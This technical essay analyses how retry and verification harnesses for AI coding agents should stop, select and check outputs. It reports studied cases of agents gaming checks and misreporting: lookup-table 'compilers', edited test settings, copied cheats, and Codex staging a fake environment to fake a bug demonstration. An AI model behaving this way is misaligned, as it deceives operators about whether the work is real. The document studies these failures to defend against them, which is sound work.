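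The study also comes close to the experiment needed to explain why METR's failure curve falls, because it locates when runs on the same task went wrong. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run. This fits the idea that agents are most likely to fail early, but 47 failed runs of one model are not enough to establish it, and in 30 of them the chance of success fell gradually over several steps rather than sharply at one.

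### A stopping procedure

These results favor a cautious procedure, in which the harness stops for success or clear failure first and relies on predictions last.

1. Run the verifier after each edit, or each group of edits, and save the first version that passes. If the verifier is trustworthy, stop there. Cim and colleagues found that 35–60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct patch, mostly spent on more tests and reading. In 1–8% of runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. They identified correct patches with hidden tests, though. With weaker tests, some of the agent's own checking may be worthwhile, so the harness can save the passing version and allow a limited number of further steps.
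2. Restart at once if the attempt has plainly ended, for example after a crash or several invalid tool calls in a row. The unused budget goes to the next attempt.
3. Otherwise, let the attempt run to a limit based on the same model's completion times for similar tasks. A sensible limit would cut off very few of the recorded successes, perhaps one in twenty. The operator should measure it again after changing the model or the harness.
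4. Act on a predicted failure only if the remaining budget would be enough for most successful attempts from the start. If it isn't, let the current attempt continue.
5. When an alarm does lead to a restart, give the new agent clean code and offer the old edits as an optional patch, once the old agent has finished its current change. If there are no edits to save, continue, since cold restarts after alarms have so far brought little or no benefit.

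For the first three rules, the operator needs records of complete attempts, with several for each task. Each record should include the task, the model and harness versions, the step at which the work first passed the verifier, the step at which the attempt ended, and why it ended. The attempts should run well past any cutoff the operator is considering, because if the harness stopped an attempt at step 30, the operator can't tell whether it would have succeeded at step 40.

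The operator should compare restarting with continuing on each task before averaging across tasks, because the overall averages can make restarting look better when it is worse. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of ten tasks, with an hour for each attempt. On five easy tasks, every attempt succeeds within 20 minutes. On five hard ones, 40% of attempts succeed, always after at least 45 minutes. Any attempt still running after 20 minutes is therefore on a hard task and has a 40% chance of success. Restarting would reduce that chance to zero, because a new attempt can't succeed in the remaining 40 minutes. Yet half of all attempts across the ten tasks succeed within 40 minutes, so an operator who used that average would wrongly expect restarting to raise the chance of success from 40% to 50%.

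Five attempts per task are enough to reveal a mistake like this one but too few to decide close cases. Jain and Vedam made 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting at particular points in particular tasks, and none passed their statistical test. By their method, an operator would need 42 failures in a row to conclude that the chance of success is below 10%, or 90 if making 156 comparisons at once.

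An alarm needs more data. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor on 11 runs at each of 350 tasks, and it caught fewer failures when they used only three or six runs per task. The operator should run a small trial before relying on automatic restarts. Each time the alarm goes off, the harness can randomly continue or restart the attempt, then record the final result and cost. The success rate of the continued attempts shows how many successes the alarm would have stopped, and that of the restarted attempts shows how good the replacements are. If both rates are near 50%, the operator needs about 390 alarms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or about 95 for a 20-point difference. An operator with fewer alarms than that should keep to the first three rules.

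## Checking the outputs and choosing among them

Stopping when an output passes the verifier makes sense only if passing is good evidence that the output is right. The strength of that evidence depends on the verifier and on how often the agent succeeds.

### What extra attempts find

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage rises with more attempts. They allowed up to 10,000 per problem in mathematics and competitive programming, and 250 per issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems related to SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt. When it had 250 attempts per issue, at least one succeeded on 56% of the issues. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

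The rise was much slower than the simple pass@k formula predicts. If every issue had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved 58% of them. They solved 29.6%, because later attempts go mostly to issues the model seldom solves. For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Each doubling of the attempts then shrinks the logarithm of coverage by the same factor, so the curve keeps climbing but more and more slowly. It doesn't always climb. The small Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

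An operator can estimate coverage without running every combination of attempts. If s of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The operator then averages the result over all the tasks.

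### The gap between finding and choosing

On the programming tasks, tests showed which attempts had succeeded. The MATH benchmark of competition problems has no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a scoring model scored highest, and a combination of the two methods. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the selection method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

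Voting fails here, as it did on the hardest checkers moves, because the right answer is often too rare to win. The researchers read 105 correct solutions to easier problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, so a scoring model could in principle pick out the rare right answer by its reasoning. The scoring model they used still couldn't do this reliably.

The gap is much narrower in some recent systems. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Critic models rejected some of the patches, and other models then compared the remaining ones in pairs. None of these models saw the hidden tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) also describes eight runs on SWE-bench Verified. Each run wrote its own tests along with its patch, and the harness ran those tests on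 the other runs' patches. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement over a single attempt each system's selection achieved.

| System and task | One attempt | At least one attempt right | After selection | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 78% |
| Kozuchi, SWE-bench Verified | 67–69% | 81.6% | 74.8% | about half |
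| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, harder MATH problems | 48.8% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 85% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | 19.5% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 43% |

Selection can improve when the model comparing the patches has more information. With a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, selection solved 67.0% of tasks when the comparing model couldn't look at the project's code and 69.6% when it could. At least one patch was correct on 79.2% of tasks, so access to the code only narrowed the gap to perfect selection from 12.2 to 9.6 percentage points.

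Some systems would gain more from better selection, and others from a better agent. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano still missed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight attempts, so better selection could not have solved them. Doubling the number of attempts raised coverage by only 0.2 points. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents given a second try after a failure, the room for improvement was instead in choosing between the two attempts. An operator can find out which applies by measuring three rates on a sample of tasks with known answers: how often one attempt is right, how often any attempt is right, and how often the output finally chosen is right.

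### How false acceptances build up

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, correct outputs always pass the verifier, and a wrong output passes with probability f. As with the checked stages earlier, a fraction p of attempts are right and pass, a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass, and the share of accepted outputs that are right is

P(right, given accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f = 5%, an accepted output is right 95% of the time if p is 50%, 69% of the time if p is 10%, and 17% of the time if p is 1%. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is right by 1/f, or 20, so even odds become 20 to 1 and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99.

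More retries don't improve these figures. The harness tries again only after a rejection, and the new attempt has the same chance of being right and the same chance of slipping through as the old one. Retrying makes it more likely that something passes, without making whatever passes any more trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for N attempts. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that one attempt passes, then

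P(a right output is chosen) = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the product can't exceed p/s. The table gives values for a hard task, with p = 1% and f = 5%.

| Attempts allowed | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

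An operator who counted only passing outputs would think the agent's success rate had risen from 6% to nearly 100%. For 95% of accepted outputs on this task to be right, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong outputs.

Rejecting correct outputs is usually less harmful because the harness can try again, but it matters when there is no second attempt. In recorded runs of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting every patch solved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only the patches that a model judged more likely right than wrong solved 25.1%.

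### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the few basic tests that come with each exercise as the verifier. To determine which solutions were correct, they used far more thorough tests that other researchers had added later. They collected at least 200 solutions from each model for every HumanEval exercise and 50 for every MBPP exercise.

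Many of the wrongly accepted solutions had ordinary bugs. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after each number's decimal point. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, passing solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

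Stroebl and colleagues then calculated how many attempts an operator should allow when wrong outputs do damage. They gave a right output a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong output that passed the check, and gave no output a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though attempts were free. In their theoretical analysis, with a penalty of 10, the best choice for almost every model was to make no attempts.

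The best cap on attempts is low because later attempts go to harder tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of exercises were easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% were hard, with a 13% success rate. A wrong solution had a 25% chance of being accepted. At these rates, 16% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Most of the exercises left for the second attempt are hard, so the share that are wrong rises to 42%. It reaches 58% on the third attempt and approaches 63% after that. If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third isn't. The number of attempts an output took is useful evidence about its quality, so the harness should record it.

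The increase was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The exercises are also far smaller than the tasks people now give agents.

When Iyengar repeated part of the analysis, the basic HumanEval tests accepted an average of 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which weak tests are more likely to miss, but they also make fewer mistakes, so their accepted solutions can still be more reliable. If a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, these values of f would make their accepted solutions right 88% and 97% of the time. A verifier's error rate depends on the agent it checks, so the operator has to measure it again after changing the model. The public tests for the competitive programming problems in Iyengar's study were stronger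 and rarely accepted a wrong program.

Tests can miss more in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two tables in a database or grouping the results. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, and required nothing beyond the written specification. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the relationship was loose.

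### Proof checkers and tests

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier with f = 0. It is a program that follows every step of a formal proof and accepts it only if each one is valid. The formula then gives 100% for any p above zero, so an operator can keep trying however rarely the agent succeeds. On miniF2F-hard, the selecting models closed less than half of the gap between one attempt and the best of several. A harness that ran the proof checker on every candidate would close all of it, with no judgement needed. (The gain from the selecting models could itself have been due to chance.)

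A proof checker only establishes that a proof is valid for the formal statement provided. If someone mistranslated the problem into formal language, the agent may prove an easier theorem, and every retry will work on the same wrong statement. Most work also has no formal statement to check against.

Tests apply to far more work, but they check only the cases their writers thought of. They also reject some correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had solutions listed as correct that failed the tests, often because the problem allowed several answers and the test accepted only one. On such problems an agent can fail with a correct solution, so some of the gain from retrying comes from luck.

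When a project has no good tests, an agent can write them, but an agent that misunderstood the task may test for the wrong thing. *VerifierBench* (2026), which scores model-written verifiers on 222 tasks, describes a verifier that rejected valid solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless database query. The agent's own example of a valid solution had failed the check. The agent said its testing was incomplete but submitted the verifier anyway.

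*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by a programmer who spent ten years at the chip designer Centaur, also criticises the tests that models write when told only to write tests. It quotes a compiler engineer who calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." The programmer prefers randomised testing, in which a program continually generates new inputs and checks that the results obey certain rules. Centaur ran such tests on about 1,000 machines, reviewed code only on request, and shipped fewer than one significant visible bug a year. It also employed about as many test engineers as designers, so its record doesn't show how well randomised testing works alone. The programmer found that test generators written by models found real bugs within minutes but missed basic kinds of input unless a person directed them.

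### Judges, votes and people

A model can judge work that no test covers, such as the market survey, but asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of nine judges has a 30% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority accepts it 10% of the time. If the answer is plausible enough that each judge has a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority accepts it 90% of the time. Adding judges lowers the quality of accepted outputs if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of right answers.

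Iyengar found both effects in existing data from eight judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine judgements instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but barely changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judgements instead of one cut the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

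Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, are more optimistic about judges. In their system, six copies of a model vote on each output, and the harness generates new outputs until enough copies approve one. They tested it on a mathematics problem where a user insists on a wrong answer. Without the voting, GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly 62% of the time. The system generated 2,405 outputs and accepted 1,000, of which 844 were right. This cut the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked output. In a second test, where a customer service bot had to keep a passcode secret, the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

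Watts and Sokol prove that adding judges can make failures exponentially rarer, provided that some good output has a higher approval rate than every bad one. From their samples, they project a failure rate of one in a trillion on the first task, at 109 times the cost without checking. There is little reason to trust this projection, because they sampled no more than 100 outputs, and a single bad answer that appeals to the judges but never appeared in the sample would break the condition. The wrong answers that fooled six of Iyengar's eight judges suggest that such answers aren't rare.

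Judges can also choose between actions before the agent carries them out. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn and a second model select one. This raised accuracy on terminal tasks by 5–10%, and the harness never had to copy the environment, which is useful when an agent works on somebody's own computer. But the selecting models were much stronger than the proposing models. Kimi-K3 solved about 88% of the tasks alone, while Qwen3.6-35B, one of the models it selected for, solved about 47%. An operator with access to the stronger model might do better to give it the task.

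Voting works without a judge if a program can compare the answers. It suits short answers and single steps, where rules such as lead-by-k voting work well if the right answer is already the most common. It is less suitable for patches because two correct patches seldom match line for line. Scoring models can choose between outputs that differ, but their quality varies by subject. In Iyengar's comparison, a combined score from many models picked right answers on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judgement.

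People can notice that an output solves the wrong problem, which none of the automatic checks does reliably. But agents can produce more code than anyone can read, and a demonstration can mislead reviewers who watch it instead. The programmer from Centaur asked OpenAI's Codex agent to find the change that had introduced a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Reproducing the bug by hand showed that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

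### How selection favours outputs that fool the verifier

So far f has stood for honest mistakes, but agents can also pass a check without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their expected outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists less obvious methods seen in software tasks, including changing which tests run, lengthening time limits, and adding a code branch that matches the settings of a visible test.

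Retrying until an output passes the tests selects for outputs that pass without solving the task, even if the agent seldom produces them. Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard task solve it and 0.5% pass by special-casing the tests. Then a third of the passing outputs don't solve the task. If the agent can't solve the task at all, every output that passes is a false acceptance.

Ranking by score can be worse than accepting the first attempt that passes, because each extra attempt raises the chance of choosing an exploit. Suppose legitimate solutions score at most 95% on a set of tests and an exploit scores 100%. With the same rate of one exploit in 200 attempts, a harness that keeps the best of 10 attempts picks an exploit about 5% of the time. This rises to 39% with 100 attempts and 99% with 1,000.

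In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden test scores after each round of revision, using three ways of deciding which version an agent should work on next. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code grew in the later rounds, and the most extreme gaps often grew too. The typical gap grew both when the harness kept returning to the version with the best visible score and when each agent revised its last version, so choosing versions by their visible scores can't be the only cause. Agents that see which visible tests fail can also add one narrow fix after another without making the features work together.

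A program written in good faith whose parts don't yet work together would fail the hidden tests in the same way as one written to game the visible ones, so the researchers go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. In either case, an operator who relies on the visible tests gets a broken program.

Memory of earlier attempts may make exploitation more persistent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models playing ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution available to any model that looked in the right place. Three models often took several games to discover this, but once they had, they almost always looked up the solution again in later games. Two other models never looked it up. A cold restart erases the discovery, but it also gives the agent another chance to make it.

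Selecting agents by score doesn't always lead to more cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), researchers chose successive agent designs by a numeric grade, then tested them on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips. Reward hacking became less common over the successive designs, though the study can't show which design changes were responsible. Selection rewards exploits only when the grader accepts them, and a plausible explanation is that these designs improved their grades mainly by doing better work.

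### Defences

The harness can prevent some exploits by denying the agent access to the verifier. It should copy the agent's changes into a clean project, restore the original tests and settings, and run the check where the agent can't reach it. This stops an agent from deleting a test or extending a time limit, but not from writing code that recognises the test inputs.

Hidden tests deal with that problem as long as they stay hidden. Suppose they catch 90% of the wrong outputs that pass the visible tests, so that f falls from 5% to 0.5%. On the task that the agent solves 1% of the time, accepted outputs are then right 67% of the time instead of 17%. A further check that catches 90% of the remaining wrong outputs raises this to 95%. But if the harness shows agents which hidden tests failed, they can fit their code to those as well. Even without that feedback, retrying until the hidden tests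 pass makes them part of the verifier, and some wrong outputs will still pass. The operator should therefore hold back another set of tests and use it only to estimate how many accepted outputs are wrong, not to choose between attempts.

The second check needs to fail in different ways from the first. For a login patch, it might try randomly generated passwords, which a table of memorised answers can't handle, or have a model read the code for branches that mention test data. If a model does the checking, one from a different family from the solver may be a better choice. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites a study in which cross-family verification worked better the less the checker resembled the solver. The programmer from Centaur reports that false bug reports fell substantially when independent agents rechecked them, and that giving the agents different roles, including a contrarian,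 worked better than repeating the same question. These are one person's observations, but they fit Iyengar's results on judges.

Clearer tasks also help. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents reward-hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones. If the written task and the tests disagree, an agent may be able to pass only by working out what the tests accept, and correcting the task is easier than catching every output produced this way.

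Before relying on any verifier, the operator should test it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The right outputs can show that a check is too strict, like the one that banned the harmless query, and the wrong ones give an estimate of f, the share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts. The wrong outputs should come from the agent's own failed attempts, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. If the verifier rejects all of 300 wrong outputs, the operator can be 95% confident that f is below 1%, which is enough for a task the agent solves half the time. For the task it solves 1% of the time, the verifier would have to reject all of about 5,600 wrong outputs to show that f is below one in 1,900. Few operators will have that many for one kind of task, so an output that passes after dozens of failures should go to a person or a much stricter check before anyone uses it.

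## When attempts fail in the same way

Extra attempts help most when they fail in different ways. Copies of one model have the same training, and a harness usually gives them the same prompt, tools and task description. If the report of the login bug identifies the wrong file, every agent starts with that file. In some systems, agents can also read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

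### Hard tasks and tempting mistakes

Some tasks are so hard that almost every attempt fails. Ten agents might try to fix an obscure timing bug and produce ten different patches, none of which works. The verifier rejects them all, and further retries mostly waste money. Such repeated failure is common in coding, where success depends far more on the task than on the attempt.

On other tasks, most attempts give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the model usually overlooks the same exception in a tax rule. A majority vote then selects the wrong answer, and a panel of judges will likewise pass an answer that fools most of them. Retrying can still work if some attempts are right and the operator has a good verifier.

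Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm. Two small models made 64 attempts at each of 198 GPQA science questions. A vote of all 64 had a lower chance of being right than a single attempt on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a few questions gained up to 70 percentage points. Even on the questions where the attempts agreed most, the winning answer was right only about half the time for Qwen and 29% of the time for Llama. Stronger models have fewer questions on which the most common answer is wrong, but voting still lowers the chance of a right answer on those questions.

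An operator can tell the two kinds of failure apart on tasks with known answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the probability that two wrong attempts at a question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n attempts are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If six attempts are wrong, four of them in the same way and the other two each in their own way, C is 12/30, or 40%. A value near 0 means that the wrong answers are scattered, so a vote can succeed even if the right answer is fairly rare. A value near 1 means that the attempts share one mistake.

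### The effective number of votes

Suppose that each of m votes is right with probability p and that every pair of votes has correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) sets out, the variance of the share of votes that are right is

p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of votes. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

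effective number of votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 100 and r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3. Ten votes already give 2.7, and at this correlation the value can't exceed 1/r, or about 3.3, however many votes are added.

Each copy of a model makes its own random choices, so on any single question the copies' results are independent, provided they can't see each other's work. Across a set of questions, their results are correlated because the chance of success varies from one question to the next. The correlation equals the variance of that chance divided by p(1 − p), where p is now the average chance of success.

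For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60% and r is 0.375, so 100 votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three independent votes at 60% accuracy would give the right majority answer 65% of the time. But a majority vote of 100 attempts by this model gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so it scores about 50%, worse than a single attempt.

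The effective number measures how much information the votes add on average, and it can't be used to predict whether the majority will be right. It also doesn't apply to retries with a reliable verifier. In the same example, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 97% of the harder questions, despite the correlation. The ceiling of 1/r assumes that each new voter is as correlated with the others as they are with each other, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions against applying it to every pattern of correlation. Adding a new kind of voter that makes different mistakes can raise the ceiling.

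### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to make program failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. A total of 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

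Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed the mistakes they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

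Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming, and several former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

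Voting still greatly improved reliability in the 1986 experiment. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input per million, so anyone who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

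*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake, which agents made in all three languages, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

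Majority votes among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for one program. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. When two of the three shared the circle mistake, the vote failed too. Voting therefore protected much better against a single bad program than against a shared mistake.

### Different models, similar errors

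Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question would count as making the same mistake.

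The 60% measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, while the r in the formula measures how often models are right or wrong on the same questions. If two models failed on the same questions but gave different wrong answers, r would be high and the matching rate low.

Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely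 helped.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

The result was similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models and a short list of options, some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. These comparisons also slightly favour the best model, because the researchers identified it on the same questions they used to score it, whereas an operator has to pick a model in advance.

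Shared errors also affect verifiers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever it matched the grader's own. Using a verifier from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Making attempts differ

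The easiest change is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. This makes the probabilities of the options more even but keeps them in the same order. For example, doubling the temperature changes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to about 47%, 33% and 19%. The most likely option still gets the most votes over many attempts, even when it is wrong. Retries become slightly more useful when the right answer is one of the less likely options, but single attempts become less accurate when it is the most likely one. A long answer involves many such choices, so the ranking of complete answers can change. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither a different temperature nor a different prompt made one model's outputs less alike.

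Turning off a model's extended reasoning makes its mistakes more varied, but also much more common. Althoubi ran the same two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on five sets of questions. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. With the larger model on MATH-500, for example, they matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. But without reasoning, fewer than half of the attempts were right on an average of 37% of questions, compared with 14% with reasoning.

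*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the model, the programming language and the prompt. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests and simulated votes among five of the rest. They compared the resulting gain in reliability with the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently.

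| What varied | Share of the possible gain when all five match | Share when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt barely helped. Asking for unconventional solutions also reduced the share that were fully correct from 40% to 38%. Writing in C or Rust lowered accuracy more, with about 35% of solutions fully correct compared with about 43% in Python. Even solutions that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

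Mixing models can also make results worse, because the added models may be weaker. The most reliable pair of models in the study reached 97%, while the best model alone reached 98%. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a stronger model could correct a weaker model's majority answer, but did not establish that this had any advantage over using the stronger model alone. Mixing models is more attractive when the operator has a reliable verifier, because one success from any model is then enough and a weaker model can't outvote a stronger one.

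Giving the attempts different information might help where these changes don't. If a specification is ambiguous, a different model will still read the same ambiguous sentence. In the repeat of the missile experiment, some of the smaller shared faults came from an unclear passage about angles, which an example of a borderline case could have clarified. For the login bug, one agent could start from the server's error log, another from a recording of a failed login and a third from the code's recent changes. Nogueira and colleagues, Ron and colleagues and Kohli all gave every attempt the same underlying task, so their results don't show whether this approach works. Each agent might also lack something it needs, so before adopting the approach, an operator should check whether single attempts succeed less often.

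### Replacements that see earlier attempts

Agents that read each other's work can fail together even on tasks they would handle well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

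Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table combines results from several of them, so small differences between its rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 96% |

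Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. But the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass, which helps to explain why many copied it after a rejection. Even honest failures had some effect, since 14% of agents that saw six correct but failing programs cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

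A retry harness can easily create the same conditions. Suppose an agent's patch passes the visible tests by special-casing them and then fails the hidden ones. If the harness offers the patch to a replacement, the new agent sees a method that passed one check before it was rejected, much like the cheats that an audit reversed. Presenting the work as the agent's own doesn't help much. When Vaid labelled an accepted cheat as the agent's earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

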